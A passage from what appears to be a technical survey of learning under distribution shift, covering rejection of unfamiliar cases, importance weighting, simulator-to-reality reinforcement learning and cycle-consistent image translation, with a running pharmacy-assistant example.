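A narrow class is dangerous if it leaves out the correct rule. If every rule ignored today's date, they would all agree in September, Rejectron would reject nothing, and the assistant would dispense the expired pack stamped June 2026. The guarantee assumes that the class contains the correct rule. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a case in which even the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to η in both training and deployment. No algorithm can then guarantee that the deployment error rate and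 the training rejection rate are both below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η is 1%.

The choice of ε also matters. If ε is 1% and packs that expired since March make up only 0.5% of September's cases, the two rules in the second example disagree too rarely for Rejectron to reject anything. If h is the faulty rule, the assistant dispenses 5,000 expired packs per million cases, and an average error rate doesn't distinguish these mistakes from harmless ones.

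### Testing for harmful shift

Modern neural networks resemble the third class more than the first, since they can often learn to give almost any answer on unfamiliar observations without changing their answers on familiar ones. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, therefore measure how easily a network can learn to disagree with a classifier already in use. Their test, the Detectron, uses a whole sample of deployment observations to assess whether that classifier can still be trusted.

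The Detectron trains a second classifier to stay accurate on the training data while disagreeing with the first on the deployment sample. As in Rejectron, one training observation has more weight than the whole deployment sample. The Detectron then trains further classifiers, up to five in all, to disagree on the remaining observations. The engineers repeat the procedure 100 times on new samples drawn from the training distribution. The test raises an alarm if the classifiers disagree on a larger share of the deployment sample than they did in 95% of these trials. Another version compares how uncertain the classifiers' combined predictions are on the two kinds of sample.

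Ginsberg and colleagues tested three real shifts, all of which substantially reduced accuracy:

- CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs of the ten kinds of object in an older set, CIFAR-10, collected in a subtly different way.
- Camelyon17 contains slides of tissue from several hospitals, which a classifier examines for the spread of cancer.
- The UCI Heart Disease data contains patients' records from health systems in different countries.

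The table shows how often each method detected the shift when given 10, 20 or 50 observations, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The Detectron figures are for the version based on uncertainty. The discriminator test trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart.

| Data | Detectron | Discriminator test | Best of the other methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 35%, 56%, 92% | 3%, 4%, 4% | 33%, 52%, 74% |
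| Camelyon17 | 97%, 100%, 100% | 11%, 59%, 59% | 42%, 62%, 89% |
| UCI Heart Disease | 45%, 88%, 100% | 15%, 51%, 98% | 15%, 36%, 66% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the discriminator did no better than chance even with 50 photographs, so failing to find a difference in a small sample is weak evidence that the classifier is safe to use. The Detectron did much better than the alternatives on the medical data, but with ten or twenty photographs it barely beat the best of them, which measured the uncertainty of several ordinary networks.

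These experiments show that the test can detect harmful shifts, but not how often it flags harmless ones, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to samples with no shift. The result also depends on when training stops. With too much training, the classifiers learn to disagree on almost everything, including samples from the training distribution, so disagreement no longer distinguishes shifted samples. Ginsberg and colleagues stop training early if accuracy on data from the training distribution falls by more than 5%. They also warn that the test may miss harmful shifts if the original classifier comes from a model class too simple for the task.

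Developers can't tell from an alarm how much less safe the system has become. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) proposes a way to estimate this when operational data can't be stored or labeled. A monitor records only how often selected neurons take values in different ranges. Engineers then remove as few cases as possible from the original test set until the remaining cases show a similar pattern, and measure performance again on those cases. This method can't reveal failures in situations missing from the original test set, and even when each neuron's pattern matches, the neurons may vary together differently.

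### The cost of computing what to reject

Rejecting whatever a discriminator classifies as test data is sometimes enough. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters and ran two tests. Half of the images were capitals in the first test, and half were thousands of nearly identical copies of a few letters that a classifier had got wrong in the second. With a suitable threshold, the discriminator gave low error rates in both tests and rejected few lower-case images like those in training. SelectiveNet, an abstaining network that is not given test data beforehand, had an error rate of 0.8% in the test with capitals and 77% in the test with copies.

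A discriminator from a limited class can fail, however. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example with four points. Training contains two points on opposite sides of the origin, u and −u, and deployment adds another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the learner has to reject the new pair. But every classifier in the class draws a straight line through the origin, which always separates a point from its opposite, so none can put u and −u on one side and v and −v on the other.

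Kalai and Kanade's *Slice-and-Dice* algorithm solves this by first dividing the observations according to the label a trained classifier gives them. One part then contains u and only one of the new points, and a line through the origin can separate those two. The algorithm trains discriminators within each part and rejects what they identify as deployment data, but it is constrained to reject almost no training data.

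This needs a less powerful learning algorithm than Rejectron does, but the problem can still be very hard. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to *reliable learning*, in which a learner must almost entirely avoid one kind of error, such as false alarms. An efficient PQ learning algorithm even for rules of the form "A and B and C", which are easy to learn without a shift, would solve a problem that has been open for decades.

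Later work makes progress by assuming that the training data has a simple known distribution, while allowing any deployment distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithms whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of input variables for several basic classes of rules, including *halfspaces*, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cut-off. The algorithm searches for a polynomial that takes much larger values on the deployment data than on the training data, and rejects the observations responsible for the difference.

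*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) uses the trained classifier's predictions in this search. For rules that join many "and" conditions with "or", the exponent in the running time grows with the square of the logarithm of the rule's size, rather than roughly with the square root of the size, as in earlier algorithms.

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, without assumptions about the data, an efficient algorithm for accepting or rejecting a whole deployment data set yields one for the seemingly harder task of judging each observation, and vice versa. When the first algorithm rejects a data set, it has found a slight difference between training and deployment. Repeating it on smaller and smaller regions turns many slight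 differences into a reliable decision about single observations. The equivalence also means that judging whole data sets is believed to be intractable even for halfspaces. For halfspaces, the task becomes tractable if the learner can request labels for cases of its choosing before it sees the deployment data. In the pharmacy, this would mean asking pharmacists about invented cases, as Christiano's synthesizer does.

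### What happens after a refusal

PQ learning doesn't address what happens after the model abstains, when the patient still needs an answer. If the network of pharmacy assistants makes a million decisions a day and abstains on 1% of them, pharmacists have 10,000 extra cases to review. In a remote clinic without a pharmacist, the patient may go without medicine.

Suppose that going without harms one patient in a thousand, and that a wrongly dispensed pack does equal harm. Abstaining is then safer only if dispensing would harm more than one patient in a thousand. The threshold's limit of 99 failures per million covers only accepted cases, so it can't be used to make this comparison. The assistant has to choose between a known risk and an unknown one, and a fixed threshold of 99% reflects neither. A sensible threshold would depend on the medicine, since a delay is usually more serious for insulin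 than for hay fever tablets.

Refusals may also burden some groups more than others. When Ginsberg and colleagues tried the Detectron on a model trained only on light-skinned celebrities, it quickly raised an alarm for people who weren't light-skinned. Withdrawing the model would protect them from its mistakes but also deny them its benefits. Goldwasser and colleagues think it is better in such cases to collect more representative data, even at greater expense.

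Stopping is riskier when an agent has already begun a task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to agents that imitate an expert over many steps. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, uses full records of the expert's behaviour from training, but its deployment data includes only the situations the expert passed through, not the actions taken. For a self-driving car, this data could be dashcam videos from a new city that don't record how the driver steered.

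SeqRejectron chooses one policy that fits the training records and a small set of others that also fit, called *validators*. The agent follows the first policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. If the expert and K validators were random draws from the same pool of policies, the expert would be the first to disagree on at most one journey in K + 1. A game-theoretic argument extends this reasoning to an expert whose policy is unknown. The number of validators therefore doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. If Rejectron were applied separately at every step, the data required would grow with the square of that length.

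The basic guarantee counts only costs incurred before the agent stops. Goel and colleagues imagine a car trained on dry roads that meets a blizzard and safely pulls over. But pulling over also requires manoeuvring on ice in poor visibility, which the training data doesn't cover. Stopping in a traffic lane may itself cause an accident.

A second version of the guarantee covers the whole journey, assuming that the expert takes over when the agent stops. It limits how much worse the combined journey can be than one driven by the expert throughout, so an agent that handed over just before an unavoidable crash would do badly by this measure. However, the expert has to take control at the same step the agent stops, and a driver who has been reading for an hour needs time to understand the situation. Where no expert is available, designers need either a fallback that works in the unfamiliar conditions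 or a check that runs before the trip begins, when refusing to leave only causes a delay.

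## Dropping and reweighting training observations

Developers can make the training set resemble deployment more closely by discarding cases that are too common or giving extra weight to those that are too rare. This is an alternative to having the system refuse unfamiliar cases, which someone else must then handle. Neither method alters the observations themselves, so the policy still receives everything it needs in each remaining case.

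### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each training case, which measures the policy's error, by the density ratio q(x)/p(x). Let L(x) be the average loss on observation x. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same in training and deployment, so the expected weighted loss in training is

Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · L(x) = Σ q(x) L(x),

which is the deployment loss. The p(x) cancels only where it is above zero, so training has to cover every observation that can occur in deployment.

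Suppose a pharmacy chain trains its assistant on 1,000 prescriptions, 950 for adults and 50 for children, and then uses it in a clinic where half the patients are children. Adults' prescriptions look the same in both settings, and so do children's. A perfect discriminator trained on equal numbers from each setting would output about 0.66 for an adult's prescription and 0.09 for a child's, which gives weights of about 0.53 and 10. Each group then makes up half of the total weight.

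Small errors in the discriminator matter here, as they do for the threshold for refusing cases. An output of 0.05 instead of 0.09 for children's prescriptions would raise their weight from 10 to 19. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem in a different task, finding which features of a data set cause a shift. It measures the shift using only whether the estimated ratio is above or below 1, which makes the result robust to a poorly calibrated classifier. Importance weighting can't do the same because it needs the size of the ratio.

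Unequal weights also make the results less precise. If w is the weight of each case, the *effective sample size* is

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the example this is 1,000²/5,263, or about 190. The weighted average loss is about as precise as an average over 190 equally weighted cases, if losses vary by a similar amount in both groups. The chain could also discard 900 of the adults' prescriptions at random, leaving 50 from each group, or 100 in total. Weighting looks better by this measure because it uses all the adults' prescriptions.

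Either way, the assistant learns about children from the same 50 prescriptions. Reweighting also requires a chain with many clinics to collect a sample and retrain the assistant for each new setting. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) make this point about label shift in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

Reweighting observations changes the loss, but a large neural network can end up almost the same whatever the weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data, the effect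 had largely disappeared.

A large network can eventually classify every training photograph correctly, which leaves no errors for the weights to trade off against each other. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse this mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The simplest case is a linear classifier that can separate the two classes perfectly. With enough training, its boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Giving an example a weight of 10 is equivalent to including ten copies of it, which doesn't change where the boundary settles.

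Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading effect of weights during long training to the loss function. A case's *margin*, m, measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. The standard loss, cross-entropy, falls roughly as e⁻ᵐ when m is large. Suppose one group has weight w, the other has weight 1, and moving the boundary increases one group's margin by exactly as much as it reduces the other's. The total loss is then lowest when the first group's margin is larger by ln w. For a weight of 10, the difference is only 2.3, which becomes negligible as training increases all the margins. If the loss instead falls as 1/m, the total is lowest when the first group's margin is √w times the other's, or about 3.2 times for a weight of 10, however long training continues.

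Wang and colleagues tested a loss of this second kind on two sets of photographs. In the first, cats outnumbered dogs by ten to one in training but not in the test. In the second, networks classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark. Its training set had 3,255 photographs in four groups, defined by hair colour and gender, and the smallest group had 33. Its test set had equal numbers from each group. All the networks in the table trained until they fitted their training data perfectly.

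| Method | Cats and dogs | Hair colour, average | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60.5% | 79.6% | 43.1% |
| Cross-entropy with importance weights | 57.8% | 79.3% | 43.1% |
| Cross-entropy after dropping cases | 58.5% | 82.3% | 72.1% |
| New loss with exaggerated weights | 67.3% | 82.4% | 53.3% |

The new loss did best when the researchers exaggerated the differences between the weights, for instance by cubing the weights for the cats and dogs. It wasn't the best method in every test. Another loss designed for unbalanced classes reached 69.3% on the cats and dogs after extensive tuning.

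Effective sample size is a limited guide to accuracy on the worst group. Weighting the four hair-colour groups equally gives an effective size of about 470, while cutting each group to 33 photographs leaves only 132. Dropping cases still gave far better worst-group accuracy, though the exact figure is uncertain because its standard error is 8.6 percentage points. Byrd and Lipton also found that dropping cases changed a network's predictions in a way that weighting didn't, and suggested it as an alternative when the training set is large enough.

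Stopping training early is another option. With importance weights and cross-entropy, it raised accuracy from 57.8% to 62.5% on the cats and dogs and from 79.3% to 84.9% on hair colour. Wang and colleagues didn't report results for an unweighted network that also stopped early, so the weights may not account for the whole gain.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains how weights affect a network early in training. The paper describes a network trained on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network first learned to tell the common digits apart, and could distinguish the two rare ones only at about step 183. With weights, it was improving on both common and rare digits by step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, a network learns to distinguish common classes faster than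 rare ones, by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance. Suitable weights make it learn all the distinctions at about the same rate, but it eventually reaches the same solution with or without them.

The fading of the weights' effect may therefore matter less when training is short. When Byrd and Lipton adapted the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically adapt BERT for three or four. They also found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large network parameters, preserved some of the effect. But the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty or the stopping time, and the density ratio doesn't indicate what either should be.

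Most of these experiments changed how common each class was, which is label shift. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, tried to test covariate shift by changing the ratio of cats to dogs within an "animal" class and of cars to trucks within a "vehicle" class. Weighting made almost no difference, but every network scored about 50%, no better than guessing, so the comparison is very weak evidence. The hair-colour test is more informative because the mix of people changes while the right answer for each photograph stays the same.

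### Correcting a robot's rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a policy learns by trial and error from rewards for good outcomes. Robots often practise in a simulator, called the source, before working in the real world, called the target. A *transition* records one step as a situation s, an action a and the next situation s′. If the simulator gets a floor's friction wrong, the same action leads to a different next situation than it would in the real world. A discriminator given one situation at a time could miss this difference, because each situation may be equally common in the source and the target.

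Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, use discriminators to change the reward instead of the weights. Their method, DARC, adds to the reward for each simulated transition the correction

Δr = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a).

If an action leads to a particular next situation half the time in the simulator but only 5% of the time in reality, the correction to the reward is −2.3. The policy loses reward for relying on outcomes that occur mostly in the simulator, so it learns behavior that would also work in reality.

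DARC estimates the correction with two discriminators. The first takes the whole transition as input, and the second takes only the situation and action. Subtracting the second's log-odds from the first's leaves the evidence from the next situation. Without the second discriminator, the policy could lose reward for an action merely because that action had been more common in the simulator, and performance was considerably worse in a test.

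Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four simulated tasks. In three, a robot arm, a two-legged runner called the half cheetah and a four-legged "ant" had all their joints working in the source environment and one disabled in the target. In the fourth, the half cheetah faced an obstacle in the target that was absent from the source. They compared DARC with eight alternatives, including training only in the source, training only in the target, fine-tuning a source policy in the target and importance weighting.

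On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat the performance that training in the target eventually reached, with five to ten times less target experience. Fine-tuning did as well as DARC on the arm and the half cheetah with the disabled joint. Importance weighting did poorly, which Eysenbach and colleagues link to the instability of multiplying by density ratios. DARC uses the logarithm of the ratio instead, which turns a ratio of 1,000 into a correction of about 7.

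In another experiment, a simulated humanoid received no reward for the task itself. Practice episodes always lasted 300 steps, but target episodes ended as soon as the humanoid fell. The correction alone taught it to stay upright for nearly the whole episode, because continuing after a fall was possible only in practice. This safe behaviour depended on the target's rule of ending episodes at a fall, without which lying on the floor would have carried no penalty.

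### Filtering transitions

A correction based only on the next situation can be too strict. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where an agent must leave a room and reach a goal on a grid. The source and target have different layouts, so some moves lead to different squares. DARC penalises those moves so heavily that the agent never leaves the room, even though the squares are about equally good places to continue from.

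Xu and colleagues instead compare *values*, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from a situation onwards. Their filter, VGDF, works as follows:

1. Use the limited target data to train several models that predict what an action would do in the target.
2. For each source transition, predict the next situation with every model and estimate the value of each prediction.
3. Check how well the value of the actual next situation in the source fits this range of estimates.
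4. Keep the 25% of transitions in the batch that fit best, and train on them together with the target data.

They report better results than earlier methods when the robots' joints or body shapes differed between the two settings. Keeping a fixed 25% of transitions can still discard useful ones when the simulator is accurate and keep misleading ones when it isn't. Routes with the same value can also differ in danger. A robot that passes a few centimetres from a person may reach its goal as quickly as one that stays a metre away, and the two routes have the same value unless the reward includes the risk.

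The theory behind these methods offers limited reassurance. Let r_max be the largest reward per step and γ the *discount factor*, by which the agent multiplies the importance of rewards for every step of delay. Xu and colleagues prove that a policy can lose at most

2γ r_max/(1 − γ)² × average TV

when it moves from source to target, where TV is the total variation distance between the next situations. For γ = 0.99 and an average distance of only 1%, the limit is 198 r_max, although the total discounted reward can never exceed 100 r_max. Their alternative limit replaces the distance with a difference in target values and has a smaller multiplier. However, the agent has to estimate those values from very little target data.

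Later methods also deal with the *offline* setting, in which the agent learns from fixed records and can't try anything new. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) selects source transitions by both their dynamics and their values. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two other approaches, IGDF and MOBODY. IGDF learns features of transitions by contrasting examples, uses them to measure the gap between source and target, and filters the source data accordingly. MOBODY learns a model of the target and generates new transitions from it. These transitions can fill gaps that filtering leaves, but the model's errors enter the training data.

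### Selecting text for language models

Language model developers have far more text than they can train on. *Importance resampling*, a method from 2023, selects text that resembles a target collection. It estimates how much more common each document's features are in the target than in the general pool, and samples documents in proportion to that ratio. The features can be as simple as counts of words and short phrases. For a pharmacy assistant, the target might be patient leaflets. If "dosage" is a hundred times as common in the leaflets as on the web, a web page that uses the word is more likely to enter the training set.

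Selection removes documents, so its effect doesn't depend on a network continuing to respond to document weights. But how well the selected documents match the target collection depends on the features used to compare them. A page that recommends ten times the safe dose may use nearly the same words as a correct leaflet, and a filter based on word counts can't separate them. The target collection also determines which pages are discarded. If the leaflets never discuss what to do when a child swallows someone else's tablets, a strict filter will discard many of the pages that do, and the model may be worse at a task the developers forgot to include.

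Matching the mix of training tasks doesn't always help much. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) studies models that learn a new task from examples in their input, using artificial numerical tasks rather than ordinary text. The researchers reweighted the training tasks to be roughly uniform over the range they already covered. When the original tasks followed a distribution with many extreme values, reweighting helped slightly, mainly under large shifts. With another family of distributions, it made almost no difference.

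### Cases that removal cannot supply

Neither weighting nor dropping can add cases that the training set lacks. In the original pharmacy example, no March case can recur in deployment, so every training case has a density ratio of zero. A real discriminator might give all 1,000 cases the same tiny weight. Engineers often rescale weights to average 1, as Wang and colleagues did to keep training stable. The effective sample size would then be 1,000, the maximum, even though the training set contained nothing from April onwards.

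The average weight before rescaling is a better warning sign, because its expected value equals the share of deployment that training covers. If a fifth of deployment cases could never occur in training, accurate weights would average about 0.8. Small gaps are much harder to detect. With the clinic's weights of 0.53 and 10, chance typically moves the average over 1,000 cases by about 0.07, so a 1% gap would go unnoticed.

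DARC has the same limitation. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source, since otherwise the robot might be unable to practise the best behaviour for the target. Their obstacle task violates this assumption, because the source has no obstacle for the robot to bounce off. DARC still succeeded, probably because the robot only had to avoid the obstacle. A robot that needed to climb over it could not have learned how from the source data.

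### Rare and dangerous cases

Matching typical deployment can also remove cases that developers included for safety. Suppose developers deliberately made 50 of the 1,000 training prescriptions examples of a dangerous drug combination that occurs in only one in 10,000 prescriptions at the clinic. The correct importance weight for each is 0.0001/0.05, or 0.002, so the 50 together count as a tenth of one case.

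A filter that drops cases could be even worse. If the discriminator trains on 1,000 prescriptions from the clinic, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains the combination. The discriminator could then treat the combination as a sure sign of training data, and the filter would delete all 50 examples. Getting every such prescription wrong would lower the assistant's average accuracy at the clinic by only 0.01 percentage points.

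Developers can avoid this by multiplying each observation's weight by how serious a mistake on it would be, much as Christiano suggests for choosing difficult cases to synthesize. If approving the dangerous combination is 10,000 times as serious as an ordinary error, its weight rises from 0.002 to 20. Developers could also set a minimum number of cases for each known hazard. Because both approaches deliberately make the training data differ from deployment, a perfect match is the wrong goal, and a discriminator should be able to tell the two apart.

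Finding hazards that nobody has listed requires an automatic signal. High loss is the obvious one, but it is ambiguous. A rare emergency tends to have a high loss because the network has seen few similar cases, but so does an ordinary case with a mistaken label. *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the emergency should get a larger weight and the mislabeled case a smaller one. Its method trains a second network to set the weights, using more information than the loss alone and a small, clean, balanced sample from the target distribution. If that sample doesn't include the emergency, the second network has no direct evidence that the case deserves more weight.

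## Rewriting simulated images to look real

A simulator can supply any number of the cases that a training set lacks and record the outcome of each action, but its images look artificial. *RL-CycleGAN* (Rao, Harris and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that learned entirely in simulation to pick objects out of a bin. It succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts but only 21% of real ones.

One remedy is to pass each simulated image through a generator that makes it look like a photograph, then train the policy on the new image with the original recorded action and reward. Christiano's synthesizer would do something similar. Roboticists have measured how well this kind of rewriting works.

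### What a discriminator lets through

The generator G turns a simulated image x into G(x). A discriminator D_Y outputs the probability that an image is a real photograph. The adversarial loss, taken from generative adversarial networks, is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y[log D_Y(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))],

where E_y is an average over real photographs and E_x an average over simulated images. Training adjusts D_Y to raise this quantity and G to lower it.

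The formula does not compare G(x) with x. Suppose half of the images in each set show a cup on the left of the bin and half show it on the right. A generator that moves every cup to the opposite side produces the same mix of images as one that leaves the cups alone, so both have the same loss. But when a cup started on the left, the simulator recorded that reaching left succeeded, while the generated image shows the cup on the right, so a policy trained on these images learns to reach the wrong way.

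For the same reason, the generator can remove all the objects from a scene if some real photographs show empty bins and the generated images as a whole still match the mix of real ones. An imperfect discriminator allows larger errors. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, a plain GAN deleted some objects, added others and left the gripper's position unclear. The policy trained on its images succeeded in 29% of real attempts, not much better than the 21% without translation.

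### Cycle consistency

The adversarial loss leaves the mapping "highly under-constrained", according to Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. Their method, CycleGAN, adds a second generator F, which turns photographs into simulated images, and a second discriminator D_X, which judges F's output. Translating an image and then translating it back should recover the original. The *cycle-consistency loss* measures how far this fails:

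L_cyc(G, F) = E_x[d(F(G(x)), x)] + E_y[d(G(F(y)), y)],

where d is a measure of the difference between two images, such as the mean squared difference between their pixels. The full CycleGAN loss is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ L_cyc(G, F),

where λ sets the importance of recovering the original. The method doesn't need pairs of images that show the same scene in both styles. Zhu and colleagues used it to turn horses into zebras and summer landscapes into winter ones.

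The new term penalises a generator that turns every scene into the same empty bin, because F couldn't restore the right objects. It doesn't penalise moving the cup to the other side if F moves it back. G can also delete an object without penalty if it leaves a faint pattern in the photograph that F can use to restore the object. CycleGAN raised the robot arm's real success rate to 61%, though its images still had a few missing or added objects.

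### Tumours that appear and disappear

The clearest demonstration that matching distributions can change an image's content comes from medicine. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained CycleGANs to convert Flair brain scans into T1 scans, which show the same tissue with different contrast. Half of the Flair scans used in training contained a tumour. They trained eleven models, varying the share of T1 scans with tumours from 0% to 100%.

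They then translated 300 new Flair scans, 53% of which had tumours, and used a separate classifier to look for tumours in the results. The more tumours the T1 training scans contained, the more the classifier found. The CycleGAN erased tumours from patients who had them when none of the T1 training scans had a tumour, and added tumours to healthy brains when all of the training scans did.

If 50% of the source scans and 20% of the target scans contain tumours, the generator can match the target distribution perfectly only by changing at least 30 scans in every hundred from diseased to healthy. The difference in tumour rates is a case of label shift, and a translator that corrects for it by altering images gives some patients the wrong diagnosis.

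Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature. The scans were computer-generated and the classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact rates mean little. The published images still clearly show the added and missing tumours.

They also trained two kinds of model on pairs of scans showing the same brain. A GAN whose discriminator received both scans changed the diagnosis less often than CycleGAN, but the size of its pixel errors still depended on the share of training scans with tumours. A model that minimised the error at each pixel was the most faithful. It failed mainly when the training scans had no tumours, because it had never learned to generate one.

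Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to interpret translated scans directly, but they don't discourage using them to train other models. Training on them has a similar problem if they keep their original labels. If the generator erases the tumour from a scan labelled "tumour", the scan becomes a mislabelled training example, like a picture of an empty bin labelled as a successful grasp.

Engineers who control the simulator can reduce the pressure to add or delete things by matching the contents first, for instance by putting about as many objects in each simulated bin as in a real one. They can't do this for differences they haven't noticed. For medical images, the review *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021) suggests an additional loss that requires the translation to preserve important features, if somebody has marked where they are.

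### Marking what has to stay

Robotics researchers had already used this idea. A simulator can label every pixel as part of the arm, an object or the bin, which gives a *segmentation mask*. GraspGAN, from *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* (2017), requires the generator to reproduce this mask along with the photograph, so it has to retain the locations of the arm, objects and bin. According to Rao and colleagues, the mask prevented objects from appearing or disappearing. GraspGAN's images looked less realistic than CycleGAN's, particularly around the arm, but the policy trained on them did about as well, with 63% success.

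*RetinaGAN* (Ho, Rao and colleagues, 2020) uses an object detector instead. The detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and estimates what each one is. The researchers first train it on labelled simulated and real images, then freeze it and train a CycleGAN. Each training step runs the detector on a simulated image x, its translation G(x) and the reconstruction F(G(x)), and a loss penalises any difference in the predicted boxes or object types. The same happens with a real photograph y, F(y) and G(F(y)). If G erases a can, the detector finds the can in x but not in G(x), so the loss rises even if F restores the can perfectly.

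The detector needed 625,000 simulated images and about 81,000 real ones, which is a lot of labelling for a single task, though it can be reused for others. It protects only what it can detect, so a detector that recognises cans but not the branding on them wouldn't detect it if the generator changed the brand.

*Contrastive* translation uses no labels. It cuts the original and translated images into patches and trains the generator so that each translated patch resembles the original patch in the same position more than it resembles patches from elsewhere in the image. Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues compared two such methods, CUT and DCL, with CycleGAN on images of a surgical robot in *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (2024). They inspected 600 randomly chosen translations by eye and found inconsistent or spurious features in 60%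 of CycleGAN's, 30.5% of CUT's and 6.5% of DCL's.

### Six Q-values

All these methods protect content that might matter. Rao and colleagues try to protect exactly what the task needs. Their method, RL-CycleGAN, uses the *Q-value* Q(s, a), which is the total future reward a robot can expect if it sees image s and takes action a, with later rewards discounted. A network learns Q-values by moving Q(s, a) towards

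r + γV(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next image and V(s′) the estimated value of continuing from there. The robot then chooses the action with the highest Q-value. If the only reward is 1 for a successful grasp, and discounting is slight, the Q-value is roughly the probability of success.

Changing the lighting shouldn't change the Q-value of an action, whereas removing the cup beneath the gripper should. RL-CycleGAN trains one network, Q_sim, on images in the simulated style and another, Q_real, on images in the realistic style. For a simulated image x and a recorded action a, the networks compute

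- q₁ = Q_sim(x, a) for the original,
- q₂ = Q_real(G(x), a) for the translation, and
- q₃ = Q_sim(F(G(x)), a) for the reconstruction.

For a real photograph y and its recorded action, they compute

- q₄ = Q_real(y, a) for the original,
- q₅ = Q_sim(F(y), a) for the translation, and
- q₆ = Q_real(G(F(y)), a) for the reconstruction.

The Q-values within each scene should agree, so the *scene-consistency loss* adds up the squared differences:

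L_scene = (q₁ − q₂)² + (q₁ − q₃)² + (q₂ − q₃)² + (q₄ − q₅)² + (q₄ − q₆)² + (q₅ − q₆)².

Suppose a grasp has a Q-value of 0.8 in the original image. G deletes the cup, which lowers the Q-value to 0.1, and F restores the cup, which returns the Q-value to 0.8. The cycle loss is close to zero, but the first three terms of the scene loss add up to 0.49 + 0 + 0.49 = 0.98.

The full objective, with the weights that Rao and colleagues used, is

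L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + 10 L_cyc + 10 L_scene + 10 L_RL,

where L_RL is the error of the Q-networks in predicting r + γV(s′). The discriminators maximise the two adversarial terms and the generators minimise them.

Networks can satisfy the scene loss without preserving anything, because all six Q-values agree if both Q-networks give every image the same value. The researchers therefore checked during training that the Q-networks could still perform the task. When they trained everything together, the generators also appeared to encode the desired Q-value in the image for the Q-networks to read. They fixed this by using L_scene to adjust only the generators and L_RL to adjust only the Q-networks. After training, they froze G and trained a new Q-network on its images.

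Q-values reflect only what affects the reward, so they have the same limitation as the filter that selects robot transitions by value. If the reward doesn't penalise hitting a person's hand, G could erase a hand from the edge of the bin without changing any of the six Q-values.

### Two grasping tests

Rao and colleagues tested RL-CycleGAN on two types of robot. In the first set-up, arms picked objects from a metal bin. The simulator contained random geometric shapes, and the real test used objects the robots had never seen. Four robots made 102 attempts each. The table shows how often policies trained only on simulated images succeeded, though the GANs learned from 580,000 real grasping attempts. The table's first two figures come from an earlier study.

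| Training images | Real success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated | 21% |
| Simulated, with random variations in appearance | 37% |
| Plain GAN | 29% |
| CycleGAN | 61% |
| GraspGAN | 63% |
| RL-CycleGAN | 70% |

The last four rows are also an *ablation*, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Removing the Q-values turns RL-CycleGAN into CycleGAN and lowers the success rate by nine percentage points. Removing the cycle loss as well lowers it by another 32 points, so cycle consistency accounts for most of the gain. If the 408 attempts were independent, RL-CycleGAN's seven-point lead over GraspGAN is about twice its standard error.

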